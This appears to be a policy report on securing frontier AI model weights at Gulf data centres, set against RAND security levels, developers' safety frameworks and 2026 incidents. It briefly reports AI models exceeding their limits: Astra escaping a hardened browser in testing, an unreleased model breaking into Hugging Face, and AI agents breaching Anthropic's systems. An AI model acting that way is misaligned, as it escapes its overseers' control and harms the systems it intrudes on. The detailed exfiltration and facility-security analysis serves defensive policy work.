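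The "vault within a vault" that Microsoft considered in 2024 goes further by isolating the chips and weights from the rest of the building. If only Microsoft's own staff could enter the inner room, the design would comply with SL4's ban on third-party access, which a shared building otherwise violates. Fewer local technicians would also have a reason to be near the servers.

The inner room's value would depend on several details. If G42's contractors built it, Microsoft would need to inspect the walls and cabling before they were closed up. Power and cooling would still come from outside the room, and someone would have to repair them. A second locked door would also give little protection against police with an order to open it, unless the machines inside could erase their encryption keys first. Microsoft has not published a design, so the idea is stronger evidence that the company saw the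 problem in 2024 than of how it protects its halls now.

OpenAI and Oracle have said less about security than about what Stargate UAE will do, and Chavez found no agreement for the project comparable to Microsoft's. OpenAI may well have strict private terms with G42. It has good commercial reasons to want them, because someone who stole a model could use it to serve OpenAI's customers at a lower price.

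The UAE contributes mostly export controls. In the Federal Register, BIS praises the country's system for controlling trade in weapons, nuclear technology and other sensitive goods. A country that runs such a system well is less likely to let a shipment of chips disappear. But its customs service would also have the power to open those shipments, so the system protects much better against smugglers than against the Emirati state.

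### The supporters' case

Patel and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, accept that weight theft is a real risk but argue that the United States can manage it. They note that American companies will run most of the machines. Those companies already treat their weights as "crown jewels" at home, where state-sponsored hackers also attack them, and would have to use the same safeguards in the Gulf. Much of the work to improve defences against states would protect weights in Texas as much as in Abu Dhabi.

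The Gulf's money and new buildings could also help with security. Patel and colleagues want the UAE to pay for US-led red teams, friendly hackers who look for flaws before real attackers do. The teams would use the experience of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to work out what attackers are likely to try. A new campus also has an advantage in shielding against electronic eavesdropping, if its builders planned for it.

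The UAE would also be taking an enormous risk if it stole a model that it can already use. It hosts American forces, and Mubadala owns 82 per cent of GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker that supplies the Pentagon. BIS puts Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. Patel and colleagues expect the deals to make both Gulf states more dependent on American technology, which Huawei has too little capacity to replace.

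This argument is strong when the thief is a third country. G42's business depends on American chips, so it has a strong reason to keep Chinese spies out of its buildings, and the UAE has the police and intelligence services to help. The argument is weaker when the thief is the UAE. Washington could freeze the UAE's investments if it detected a theft, but it might hesitate to confront such a large investor and military partner over a suspicion.

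Supporters also have an answer to concerns about smuggling. In May 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that keeping chips out of China's hands was not difficult, because someone could visit the data centre and "count the server racks to make sure the chips are still there." He is right that counting is practical. Nvidia's standard GB300 rack is taller than a person and holds 72 graphics processors, so 100,000 of them would fill about 1,400 racks. One inspector could count those in a day or two.

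Sacks was talking only about diverted chips and did not claim that counting racks would protect model weights. It would be unfair to criticise him for that, but equally wrong to cite rack counts as an answer to critics who worry about stolen models.

### Missing chips and stolen weights

Many of the measures that officials, companies and supporters describe help with only one of the two problems.

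| Measure | Against missing chips | Against stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Counting server racks | Yes | No |
| Software that reports a chip's location | Partly; someone with physical access can fake it | No |
| Identity checks on customers | Not directly, but they limit remote use by Chinese companies | A little, by keeping hostile customers off shared machines |
| Secure shipping and inspection on arrival | Yes | Partly, by revealing altered parts |
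| Cameras inside and around the building | Yes | Yes, if the US company controls the recordings |
| Vetting of staff | Partly | Yes, but against the host only if it covers ties to the host |
| Dedicated machines and narrow interfaces | No | Yes |
| Caps on outgoing data | No | Yes, except for a stolen drive or key |
| Secure enclaves for the weights | No | Yes, within the limits of current confidential computing |

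The measures in the upper half are the easiest for a government to check from outside, which may be one reason officials talk about them so much. An inspector can see a rack, but needs technical access and the company's cooperation to find out whether a cap on outgoing data works or who can release a decryption key.

Patel and colleagues propose four layers of security. They would keep the weights in secure enclaves that customers' software cannot access, and would monitor and limit every channel through which weights could leave. Limits on outgoing data and protection of the supply chain belong at SL3 and SL4. For everyday cybersecurity, though, their baseline is what a good American cloud company such as CoreWeave already does, including a software partition between customers who share a cluster. SL3 calls for dedicated machines instead. They want protection against "highly resourced state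 actors", which would require at least SL4, but part of their proposal is nearer to SL2.

The next table estimates the highest security level that each package could support if fully implemented. The estimates apply RAND's definitions to public information, and none of the packages specifies a level.

| Package | Status in December 2026 | Estimated RAND level | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule conditions | Never enforced | About SL3 | No specific checks on the host state |
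| November 2025 licence conditions | Text unpublished | Unknown; SL2 to SL3 if they resemble the Diffusion Rule | May cover only chips |
| July 2026 rule | In force | None set | Leaves security to the companies |
| Microsoft–G42 agreement | Text unpublished | SL2 to SL3 | Unclear which US standards apply |
| Microsoft's "vault within a vault" | Considered in 2024 | SL3, with parts of SL4 | No public design |
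| SemiAnalysis's four layers | Proposal | SL3, with parts of SL4 | Building staff may still reach the machines |
| Sacks's rack counts | Proposal | None | Cannot detect copying |

A site could combine several of these. If OpenAI put its servers in an inner vault that only its own staff could enter, followed all of SemiAnalysis's advice and had an outside assessor certify the result each year, the site would be well past SL3 in some respects. To reach SL4, OpenAI would still have to replace the software limits on outgoing data with physical ones and hire the security staff that RAND's benchmark requires. It would also need confidential computing that withstands someone with physical access to the machine, which chipmakers do not yet promise.

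## Which models need the higher levels?

The case for SL4 in the Gulf assumes that a state would go to some trouble to steal the weights, which is more likely for some models than for others. OpenAI has run GPT-5.2, now a year old, in the UAE, and similar machines there could run a model the company has not yet released. A thief would value the two very differently. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have voluntary frameworks that tie a model's security to what it can do.

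### Matching security to ability

These frameworks are based on the assumption that the harm from a theft depends on what the model lets the thief do that they couldn't do before. Strong security costs money and slows research, so protecting every model at SL4 would be wasteful. A developer sets capability thresholds in advance, tests its models against them, and tightens security when a model reaches one.

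Google also considers whether the people who would gain most from a model could steal it. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends only a little more than SL2 for a model that helps groups with low to medium resources use biological or chemical weapons. These groups would gain the most from the model but are unlikely to be as good at theft as OC3 attackers.

This reasoning is weaker in the Gulf, where the likeliest thieves are states. A state with its own weapons scientists would gain less from such a model, but it could pass the weights on or accidentally leak them. Google recommends the same level for models that help with cyberattacks, even though it accepts that well-resourced states might be interested in them. It expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage, and thinks stricter security would slow innovation too much.

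### What triggers stronger security

Version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, raised the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The framework uses RAND's levels but follows their goals rather than RAND's lists of measures. SL2+ starts from SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, for example through background checks and a dedicated insider-risk team. These are roughly the attackers SL3 is meant to stop.

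OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, and gives no RAND level for either. A High model requires layered defences, strictly limited access, approval from several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and outside audits. These controls probably amount to SL2 with parts of SL3. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that threshold. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called for OpenAI to explain which attackers it plans to withstand and to aim, at least, to keep SL5 possible. OpenAI began another rewrite in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but has not yet published it.

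Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" in two cases, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" its industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It plans to maintain or improve its own current protections, which it calls ASL-3, and to fund research into much stronger security.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that some protections, including a RAND security level, now depend on other companies adopting them too. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

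The table gives the main thresholds in the companies' own words.

| Company | Ability | Response for the weights | RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | "Provides sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause severe harm | Extra protection against insiders and non-state attackers | SL2+ |
| Google | "Has been used to accelerate AI development", well beyond historical rates | Stronger barriers to copying and to anyone acting alone | SL3 |
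| Google | "Can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities, at similar cost | Isolated weights and stronger data-centre security, if the whole field does the same | SL4 |
| OpenAI | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | High security controls | None given |
| OpenAI | Critical: "capable of recursively self improving" | Halt development until Critical controls are specified | None given |
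| Anthropic | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed for new biological or chemical weapons | Own plan: at least ASL-3 | SL4, as an industry recommendation |
| Anthropic | "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier teams" of researchers | Own plan: research into stronger security, and close monitoring of its AI development | SL4, as an industry recommendation |

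None of the three companies recommends SL5. Google reserves SL4 for models that automate AI research, and Anthropic also recommends it for models that could help create new weapons. Both attach conditions about the rest of the industry, so neither has unconditionally promised SL4 for its own models.

Anthropic has also found its research threshold hard to apply. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" (Anthropic, 2026). It has since revised the threshold more than once. If a Gulf agreement raised security only after a developer declared that a model had crossed such a threshold, the increase could therefore come too late.

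### The first Critical model

OpenAI's framework had its first real test in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold. In one test, Astra found two unknown software flaws and used them in a working attack. In another, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

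OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it improved its safeguards, then judged the model safe enough to release. It wanted to prevent criminals from using Astra and to prevent Astra from taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. It did not discuss theft of the weights, though it promised more detail on security at launch. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter isolation of research machines from the internet. This should also make theft harder, but its main purpose was to contain the models.

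Theft of the weights would undo most of the protection against misuse, because a thief could get around both the model's refusals and OpenAI's plan to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to approved users. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the disallowed requests in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra was not on OpenAI's list of models for the UAE in late November. If OpenAI adds it, the UAE will host weights that the company classes as Critical.

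### Models that run abroad

None of the three frameworks sets a different security level for a model that runs abroad or in a partner's building. The consequences depend on how each company defines its requirements.

Google, like RAND, defines a level by its goal. If the host state made theft easier in Abu Dhabi, Google would need more guards, inspections or technical barriers to reach SL3 there than in a country whose government was unlikely to steal the weights, even without a special rule for the location. OpenAI mainly lists controls, and the same list could produce different results in two countries. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, commits OpenAI to access controls and inspections at the sites that host its unreleased weights, but does not specify who should carry out the inspections when another company owns the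 building.

Anthropic comes closest to a rule about partners. A senior official there must check that major contracts, including deployment partnerships, are consistent with its policy. The company also recommends security that can stop the strongest plausible attackers not bound by an industry-wide safety regime. No such regime binds the UAE or Saudi Arabia, so the recommendation would cover either host state if it wanted the weights.

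Anthropic's existing protections may be less suitable for Gulf data centres. In May 2025 it said that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders or any insider controlled by a state. It argued that only a few employees could steal a model, and that dangerous users were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal its weights. That argument leaves out a local partner's technicians, who may also have physical access. Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer defines ASL-3 in the same detail, so its actual protection may be broader.

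### Three uses of a Gulf site

A stolen model loses most of its value once anyone can download one that is just as good. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated on 3 December that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer lag in cybersecurity. A thief's remaining lead is roughly this lag minus the time since the stolen model's release.

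**Serving an older model.** GPT-5.2 has passed both limits, so a thief would gain little over what they could download for free. The weights might still help them study OpenAI's methods or get around the safeguards of related models. GPT-5.6 is harder to judge. It was on the market by the end of August 2026, so the best downloadable models had probably caught up with it in general ability by December. Its lead in cybersecurity could last up to four months longer. The case for SL4 is weaker at a site that runs nothing newer than GPT-5.6, because a state would have less reason to steal the weights.

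**Serving the newest public model.** A thief who took the weights on release day would have a lead of about three months in general ability and six or seven months in cybersecurity. Two months later, those leads would shrink to about one month and four or five months. The stolen copy would be worth more if the developer restricted the most dangerous abilities to a few approved customers. Some of the benefit could outlast the lead. For example, a spy agency that used the model to break into a network could still have access a year later.

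**Training or running an unreleased model.** A thief who steals an unreleased model also gains the time before its release. If a developer kept a model to itself for four months, the thief's total lead would be about seven months in general ability and ten or eleven in cybersecurity. If the model were never released, the developer's customers and competitors might not know what it could do, and defenders could not use it to find flaws before the thief did.

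Training a model in a data centre exposes more than running it there, including some saved versions from before the developer taught it to refuse harmful requests. Formal safety tests may also come too late to set the right security level from the start. Google requires a full assessment before a new model's first external release, though it also tests earlier versions as it sees fit. OpenAI requires suitable security while it is developing a model with "High" capability, but this depends on recognising the model's abilities in time.

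The first two buildings at Stargate UAE, with an estimated 253,000 H100 equivalents, are probably too small for the largest training runs. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected a cluster of 320,000 to be about a year behind the frontier by 2027. They also thought that more than a million could be enough for the world's largest training cluster, and Stargate UAE's full gigawatt would have about two million. They proposed the same security standard for developing advanced models as for deploying them. A single standard is simple to enforce, but it is probably too strict for an old model and too weak for an unreleased one.

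A developer's own researchers could also run an unreleased model in the Gulf to write code or plan experiments, which takes far fewer chips than a frontier training run.

### Does the open-weight gap make theft less important?

Sceptics can argue that SL4 is a poor investment if it protects a lead of only three months. An OC4 operation can cost $10 million and take a year. A thief who spent a year trying to steal a particular model would probably get it after an equally good one had become freely available.

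Google and OpenAI partly accept this in their frameworks. Google may lower its recommended security level if a model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. OpenAI also considers what other available systems can already do. This reasoning is sound for old models.

The argument is less convincing for a site that always serves the newest model. A thief can spend the year getting into the site, then take each new release and, for as long as the access lasts, stay about three months ahead of everyone who relies on downloads. A host state is well placed to do this because it keeps its access to the building when a model is replaced.

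The delay also varies by ability. In cybersecurity, the area in which OpenAI first classed a model as Critical, it is about twice the three-month figure. If that delay stays the same, downloadable models should match Astra in cybersecurity in about spring 2027, and until then its weights would be worth stealing. These figures cover only recent months, so a developer planning security for a building that will last decades can't assume that the delay will stay this short.

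The value of the lead also depends on who steals the model. The UAE can download Kimi K3.1 Pro like anyone else. Chinese companies already make the best downloadable models, and a stolen American model could help them close the remaining gap.

A developer could use the gap to reduce the security it needs. If it waited about seven months before sending each model to the Gulf, a thief there would rarely gain much. Gulf customers would have to accept older models or send their requests to data centres elsewhere. OpenAI seems to be doing the opposite, since the delay before its models reach the UAE has been shrinking.

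### Unreleased models and automated research

Neither estimate of the gap covers unreleased models, because Raschka and Epoch AI compared only models that the public can use. In August 2026 OpenAI had at least two important unreleased models: Astra, and another that had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios. A thief who took Astra then would have had it before the public did and before OpenAI had finished strengthening its safeguards.

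The reply to the sceptics is strongest for models that can do AI research. A thief could use such a model to build a better one, then use that to build the next, and might already have a better model by the time an equivalent of the stolen one could be downloaded. This is why Thiergart and colleagues designed their SL5 draft mainly for laboratories close to automating AI research.

One way to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold is to complete a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and sustain that speed for several months. A three-month lead would then be worth about three generations of models, compared with less than one at the 2024 pace.

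But the thief would still need chips, data and engineers. Google expects the first large gains to come from groups of models built into a company's research process, so one stolen model would give the thief only part of the benefit. This is a reasonable argument for SL3 while people still do much of the work. The argument weakens once a model can replace whole research teams, at which point Google recommends SL4.

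The table gives estimates of the security level that follows from each side's reasoning. A site that runs several models needs the level of its most sensitive one, unless each model has fully separate machines and staff.

| Use of the Gulf site | Thief's lead over downloadable models | If the open-weight gap is the main consideration | If state theft is the main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving a model more than about seven months old | Little or none | SL1 to SL2 | SL2 |
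| Serving the newest public model | About three months; six or seven in cybersecurity | SL2 to SL3 | SL4 |
| Training or running an unreleased model | The same, plus the time until release | SL3, because the public gap is a poor guide | SL4 |
| Training or running a model that automates AI research | Could grow after the theft | SL4, because the gap no longer limits the harm | SL4 to SL5 |

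## Do American data centres meet the level asked of the Gulf?

The main reason to require SL4 at a site that serves the newest public models is the value of the weights, which are worth as much to a thief whether they are stored in Texas or Abu Dhabi. Supporters of the Gulf projects could therefore accuse critics of a double standard, because American sites probably don't meet SL4 either. They would be largely right about the American sites, but whether that justifies lower security in the Gulf depends on which thieves the security is meant to stop.

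### Estimates for US developers

In her talk on 30 May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4 and that some were much lower. The companies had not published their levels, so this was her judgement, presumably based on her dealings with them. She also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which RAND's benchmark does not allow at SL2 or above.

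*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a more recent essay from about mid-2026, describes frontier AI companies' security as "broadly equivalent" to SL3, with a few SL4 measures. According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, some of the company's machines run only approved programs. Anthropic also limits outgoing data, but it does so through the network, while SL4 requires limits in hardware. OpenAI may be taking similar steps but has published less about them.

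The two estimates suggest some progress in a year, from a little below SL3 to about SL3. But different people made them, and neither comes from an audit.

A company can also drop a level without changing its defences, because RAND defines each level by which attackers fail, and AI is making attackers better. The same essay reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the model's findings in June 2026. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, had told a hearing that the model broke into almost all of the classified systems "not in weeks but in hours". The government was cooperating in these tests, so an outside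 attacker would probably have found it harder. Still, RAND's SL5 benchmark borrows from the rules for Top Secret intelligence, and such rules may now protect a system less well than they did in 2024.

### What existing standards leave out

US developers would also struggle to prove that they had reached a level, because the usual security standards don't deal with model weights. In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation examined the most widely used ones:

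- four publications from NIST, the US standards agency: its Cybersecurity Framework, its AI Risk Management Framework, SP 800-53 (a catalogue of controls for federal systems) and SP 800-171 (for contractors that hold sensitive unclassified data)
- ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security
- SOC 2, a type of audit that cloud companies often show their customers
- the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body

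The foundation concluded that these standards work well for the ordinary data centres and office systems they were written for, and that AI sites still need many of their controls. But the standards were not designed for training frontier models, and the foundation found six main gaps.

| Gap | Why it matters at an AI data centre |
|---|---|
| Traffic between machines | The standards concentrate on data entering and leaving a site, but training moves huge amounts of data inside it, where inspection is difficult |
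| Remote management | Someone who takes over the systems that control servers and update their built-in software can spread through a whole cluster |
| Hardware supply | So few companies make the specialised parts that buyers have little power to demand better security |
| Checkpoints | Each version saved during training is a portable copy of the model, and the standards do too little to restrict access to it |
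| Monitoring | Ordinary tools may not keep up with the volume of data, and stopping a cluster to investigate wastes expensive computing time |
| Stray signals | The standards rarely call for enough shielding outside classified buildings |

These gaps also weaken some demands critics make of the Gulf. The contractor standard Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed is probably SP 800-171, and the Diffusion Rule required FedRAMP High, which builds on SP 800-53. A Gulf operator could meet either standard and still have a poorly protected management network. The Diffusion Rule closed part of the gap with its own conditions on storing weights and narrowing interfaces, but those conditions no longer exist.

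The foundation studied the simplest case, a training site with one owner and one tenant, and expects other ownership arrangements and uses to create further problems. Stargate UAE's owner and its operators are different companies, so the standards probably fit even less well there.

The foundation recommends starting from NIST's strictest set of controls and adding a supplement for AI until someone writes a standard for AI data centres. The supplement would treat checkpoint storage and the server-management network as some of the most sensitive parts of the site. It would be as useful in Texas as in Abu Dhabi, though the Gulf version would also need a chapter on a host state that controls the building.

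### The incidents of 2026

Two incidents in October 2026 drew attention to security at American developers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported any access to model weights.

The first involved Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, which tested Anthropic's defences under its programme for outside researchers. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes how Cathedral's AI agents got in through third-party software for sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic maintained that the agents never reached source code or weights.

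Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026). Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity, and the company cut off access the same day. The two companies disagree about how serious the findings are and whether Cathedral disclosed all its testing. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for *The Washington Post*. He considered the problem significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网).

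A test lasting days is much closer to an OC2 or OC3 operation than to a state's. It shows that such an attacker could get into Anthropic's business systems, but it provides little evidence about the machines that hold the weights. The failed attempt on Anthropic's own software is mildly reassuring, but a spy could still use salary records and private messages to choose an employee to bribe.

An outside company was also the weak point in April 2026, when a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected users. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that they got in on the day Anthropic announced the release. They used a contractor's access, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. They could use the model, but there is no report that they copied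 it. A Gulf site would add more outside companies, including the building's owner.

The second October incident was at OpenAI, which found a recording device behind a television in a San Francisco conference room on 30 September. On 9 October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that he is charged with intercepting conversations. OpenAI had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint doesn't explain what he wanted with the recordings, and ABC News reports no allegation of government involvement.

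If the allegations are true, an employee planted a device in a room he had no authority to enter, and OpenAI discovered it within days. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, among other attackers, so the case is a reason to doubt that every part of OpenAI was at SL3. It is not evidence that OpenAI's weights were easy to steal.

### What US law requires at home

No federal law sets a security level for model weights in the United States. The Diffusion Rule covered exports, so it would not have required anything of a data centre in Texas even if the government had enforced it. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime, but the law against it doesn't specify how owners should protect them.

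California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to setting a mandatory level of weight security. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised copying or changes. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But the developer chooses the level, so a company that promised only SL2 and achieved it would comply.

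The law's reporting rules are also weak for this purpose. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but weight theft counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model, the developer might not have to report the theft under that heading.

The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 could eventually add requirements for protecting model weights. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are due to set minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. They have also promised a plan for technical safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December, according to the Chinese financial news report *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限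 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (中财网, 2026). The commitments listed in that report do not mention model weights. The control standards could easily include them, but nobody has publicly promised that they will.

The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though they operate many of the data centres where other companies' models run. A standard that covered only the developers' own offices and staff would miss much of the security problem because it would leave out these data centres.

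For now, weight security in the United States depends mainly on the companies' own policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the US research organisation METR, finds measures to secure weights in the policies of 12 developers. One of them is the Emirati company G42, which has made the same kind of written commitment as its American partners.

### Why the Gulf may still need more

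The objection overlooks that "the same standard" could mean either the same list of measures or the same chance of stopping a thief. A Gulf site with the same locks, guards and software as an American one would still be less safe from the Gulf state hosting it, which can send its own people into that site but not the American one. The Gulf site would therefore need more protection to have the same chance of stopping a thief.

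The US government has and uses similar powers over American sites. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two latest models, and Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers, the Associated Press reported. An American developer may reasonably worry about such orders. But critics of the Gulf projects want to keep American weights away from foreign governments, and the US government's power over a data centre in Texas doesn't give a foreign government access to it.

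Responding to a theft would also be harder in the Gulf than in the United States. When OpenAI found the device, it could install a camera in its own conference room to see who came back for it, and the FBI arrested the engineer nine days later. In a building that G42 owns, OpenAI might need permission for the camera. It would also have to report a suspect to the Emirati police, who might be reluctant to help if the suspect worked for an Emirati agency.

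American data centres have less of an advantage in vetting than it seems. US agencies can investigate people in ways that a private company can't, but Thiergart considers the government's clearance process too slow for the AI industry. She also points out that a very high proportion of the laboratories' technical staff are not US citizens and would be hard to replace. Foreign governments can recruit insiders in the United States too, as Saudi Arabia did with a Twitter employee in San Francisco. A US location mainly makes recruitment harder and gives employees somewhere safe to report an approach.

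Even if American sites are poorly secured, a poorly secured Gulf site adds to the risk of theft. Suppose, for illustration, that a foreign state has a 20 per cent chance of stealing a model from American sites in a given year. If a Gulf site adds an independent 20 per cent chance, the total rises to 36 per cent. If better security cuts the Gulf site's chance to 5 per cent, the total is 24 per cent.

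But the same calculation supports part of the objection. Cutting the American chance to 5 per cent and leaving the Gulf's at 20 would also bring the total down to 24 per cent. A state such as China can choose which copy to attack, so making the Gulf site far more secure than the American ones would mostly shift its attacks to Texas or California. Critics who justify SL4 by pointing to China should therefore ask for it at every site that holds the same weights, because the threat from China does not explain why the Gulf should be treated differently.

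The UAE could reach a copy of the weights in Abu Dhabi much more easily than one in Texas, so extra protection in Abu Dhabi reduces the risk of theft by the host state even if American security stays the same. The objection that American data centres don't meet the same level is therefore weakest against demands for American guards, independent inspections and control over who enters the server halls, and strongest against demands for better software and network security, which American sites need just as much.

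Matching American security may not be enough for Gulf sites. If American sites are at about SL3, Gulf sites at the same level would still leave the newest models open to routine operations by capable states.

Even an excellent Gulf site would depend on security in the United States. If OpenAI keeps its decryption keys in the United States, as it should, an attacker who took over the server that releases them could send a key to any machine they chose. The attacker would then need only a copy of the encrypted weights, and physical security in Abu Dhabi would not protect the key. OpenAI can't credibly claim SL4 for its weights in the Gulf until the American systems that control them also meet SL4.

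## Could a Gulf site reach the highest level?

A commercial AI campus can't reach SL5 today, in the Gulf or in the United States. RAND believes that someone could build a far more limited SL5 facility now, but it would depend on strict control over physical access to the machines. That control is hard to guarantee where another government runs the borders, licenses the builders and issues the visas. SL4 is more achievable, but it would require the host state to give up more control than either Gulf government has publicly offered.

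### What the draft standard requires

The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues adds to SP 800-53, the federal catalogue of controls. It covers only the measures that companies have to plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The SL5 Task Force wants frontier laboratories to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to. RAND estimated in 2024 that the missing measures would take about five years, which gives roughly the same date.

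The draft centres on a network with no connection to the outside. The network can link several sites if the traffic between them passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic. It contains "weight enclaves", the only places where machines can read the protected weights. Each enclave must fit in one building and run only code that the laboratory has tested and signed, so researchers can't write and run programs there as they go. A hardware limit slows outgoing data so much that copying the weights would take impractically long, and any larger transfer has to leave on an encrypted drive.

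These rules would change how a Gulf site could be used. The SL5 network can't contain anything the public can reach, so OpenAI could not run its current service for Emirati customers inside it. Even prompts count as outside data, which must be held in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening. To train one model across enclaves in Texas and Abu Dhabi, a laboratory might need couriers to carry drives between them every day, through Emirati customs. According to the draft, training across several sites may be infeasible.

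The building would follow the parts of ICD 705, the US directive on rooms for intelligence secrets, that suit the threat. Its walls, floor and ceiling would form an unbroken shell, people would enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and nobody could bring in a wireless device. Racks that process protected models would stand in shielded enclosures that cut the power of electromagnetic emissions by a factor of ten billion (100 decibels). Only staff at the highest of five vetting levels could enter without an escort, so a visiting engineer from the chipmaker would need one throughout. The company would recheck these staff every 13 months, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times.

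Suitable chips are further off than suitable buildings. Thiergart and colleagues want processors that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the surrounding server or physically attacks the chip. These would need tamper protection around the cores and memory, where the weights are unencrypted, and perhaps a mechanism that erases secrets when it detects interference. Chipmakers have to include such features before they finalise a design, so a laboratory that asks for them after the chips go on sale is years too late. Even an attacker who can run only approved operations might arrange them in an order that leaks the weights. The draft describes two promising ways to prevent this, but in June 2026 the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still listed whether they will work for training and inference, and whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

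The March draft has no rules for data centres abroad, and comes closest with an open question about how to screen non-US citizens and staff in international offices to an equivalent standard. The introduction to the June update by Thiergart and colleagues doesn't mention foreign data centres either. All sites on the network have to meet the same requirements, so the draft doesn't forbid a foreign one, but several of its arrangements would work less well abroad. For example, the company's security chief or the site's security manager would certify the building, instead of a government official. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much assurance this gives even in the US. In Abu Dhabi, whoever certified the building would have to judge whether Emirati builders had hidden anything in the walls, without access to US intelligence files on them.

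### RAND's stripped-down facility

RAND's August 2026 design instead removes most of what an attacker could use. It divides the data centre into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. An attacker who gets into a part that only receives data can't send anything back through the diode. But stolen weights could still leave through an outbound diode, so the design also needs strict rules about what may cross. RAND wants engineers to verify these rules formally, which means proving mathematically that a component follows its specification.

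In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) design an AI data centre using a method from safety engineering that starts from the losses an organisation must avoid instead of a list of known attacks. They list every step an AI data centre performs, cut the ones it could do without, and set rules for the rest. Their facility has fixed software, no networking, few incoming goods and hardly any on-site staff, and its users have to accept delays and interruptions. They think adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". Stargate UAE appears to be a general-purpose data centre, and its first two buildings are already up.

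RAND's claim that such facilities are possible with proven technologies seems to conflict with the Task Force's view that suitable chips do not yet exist. The likely explanation is that RAND's design relies on restricting access to the chips, while the Task Force wants chips that stay secure even after an attacker reaches them. A facility with fixed software, one-way links and very few visitors can use weaker chips because an attacker has so few ways to reach them. Either approach might be enough for a site in Texas. In the Gulf, the host state is the party most likely to get inside, so RAND's design would be weakest where the site most needs protection, and the chips that could make up for this are not on sale. RAND also recommends detailed design work and prototypes as the next step, so its design has yet to be shown to work in practice.

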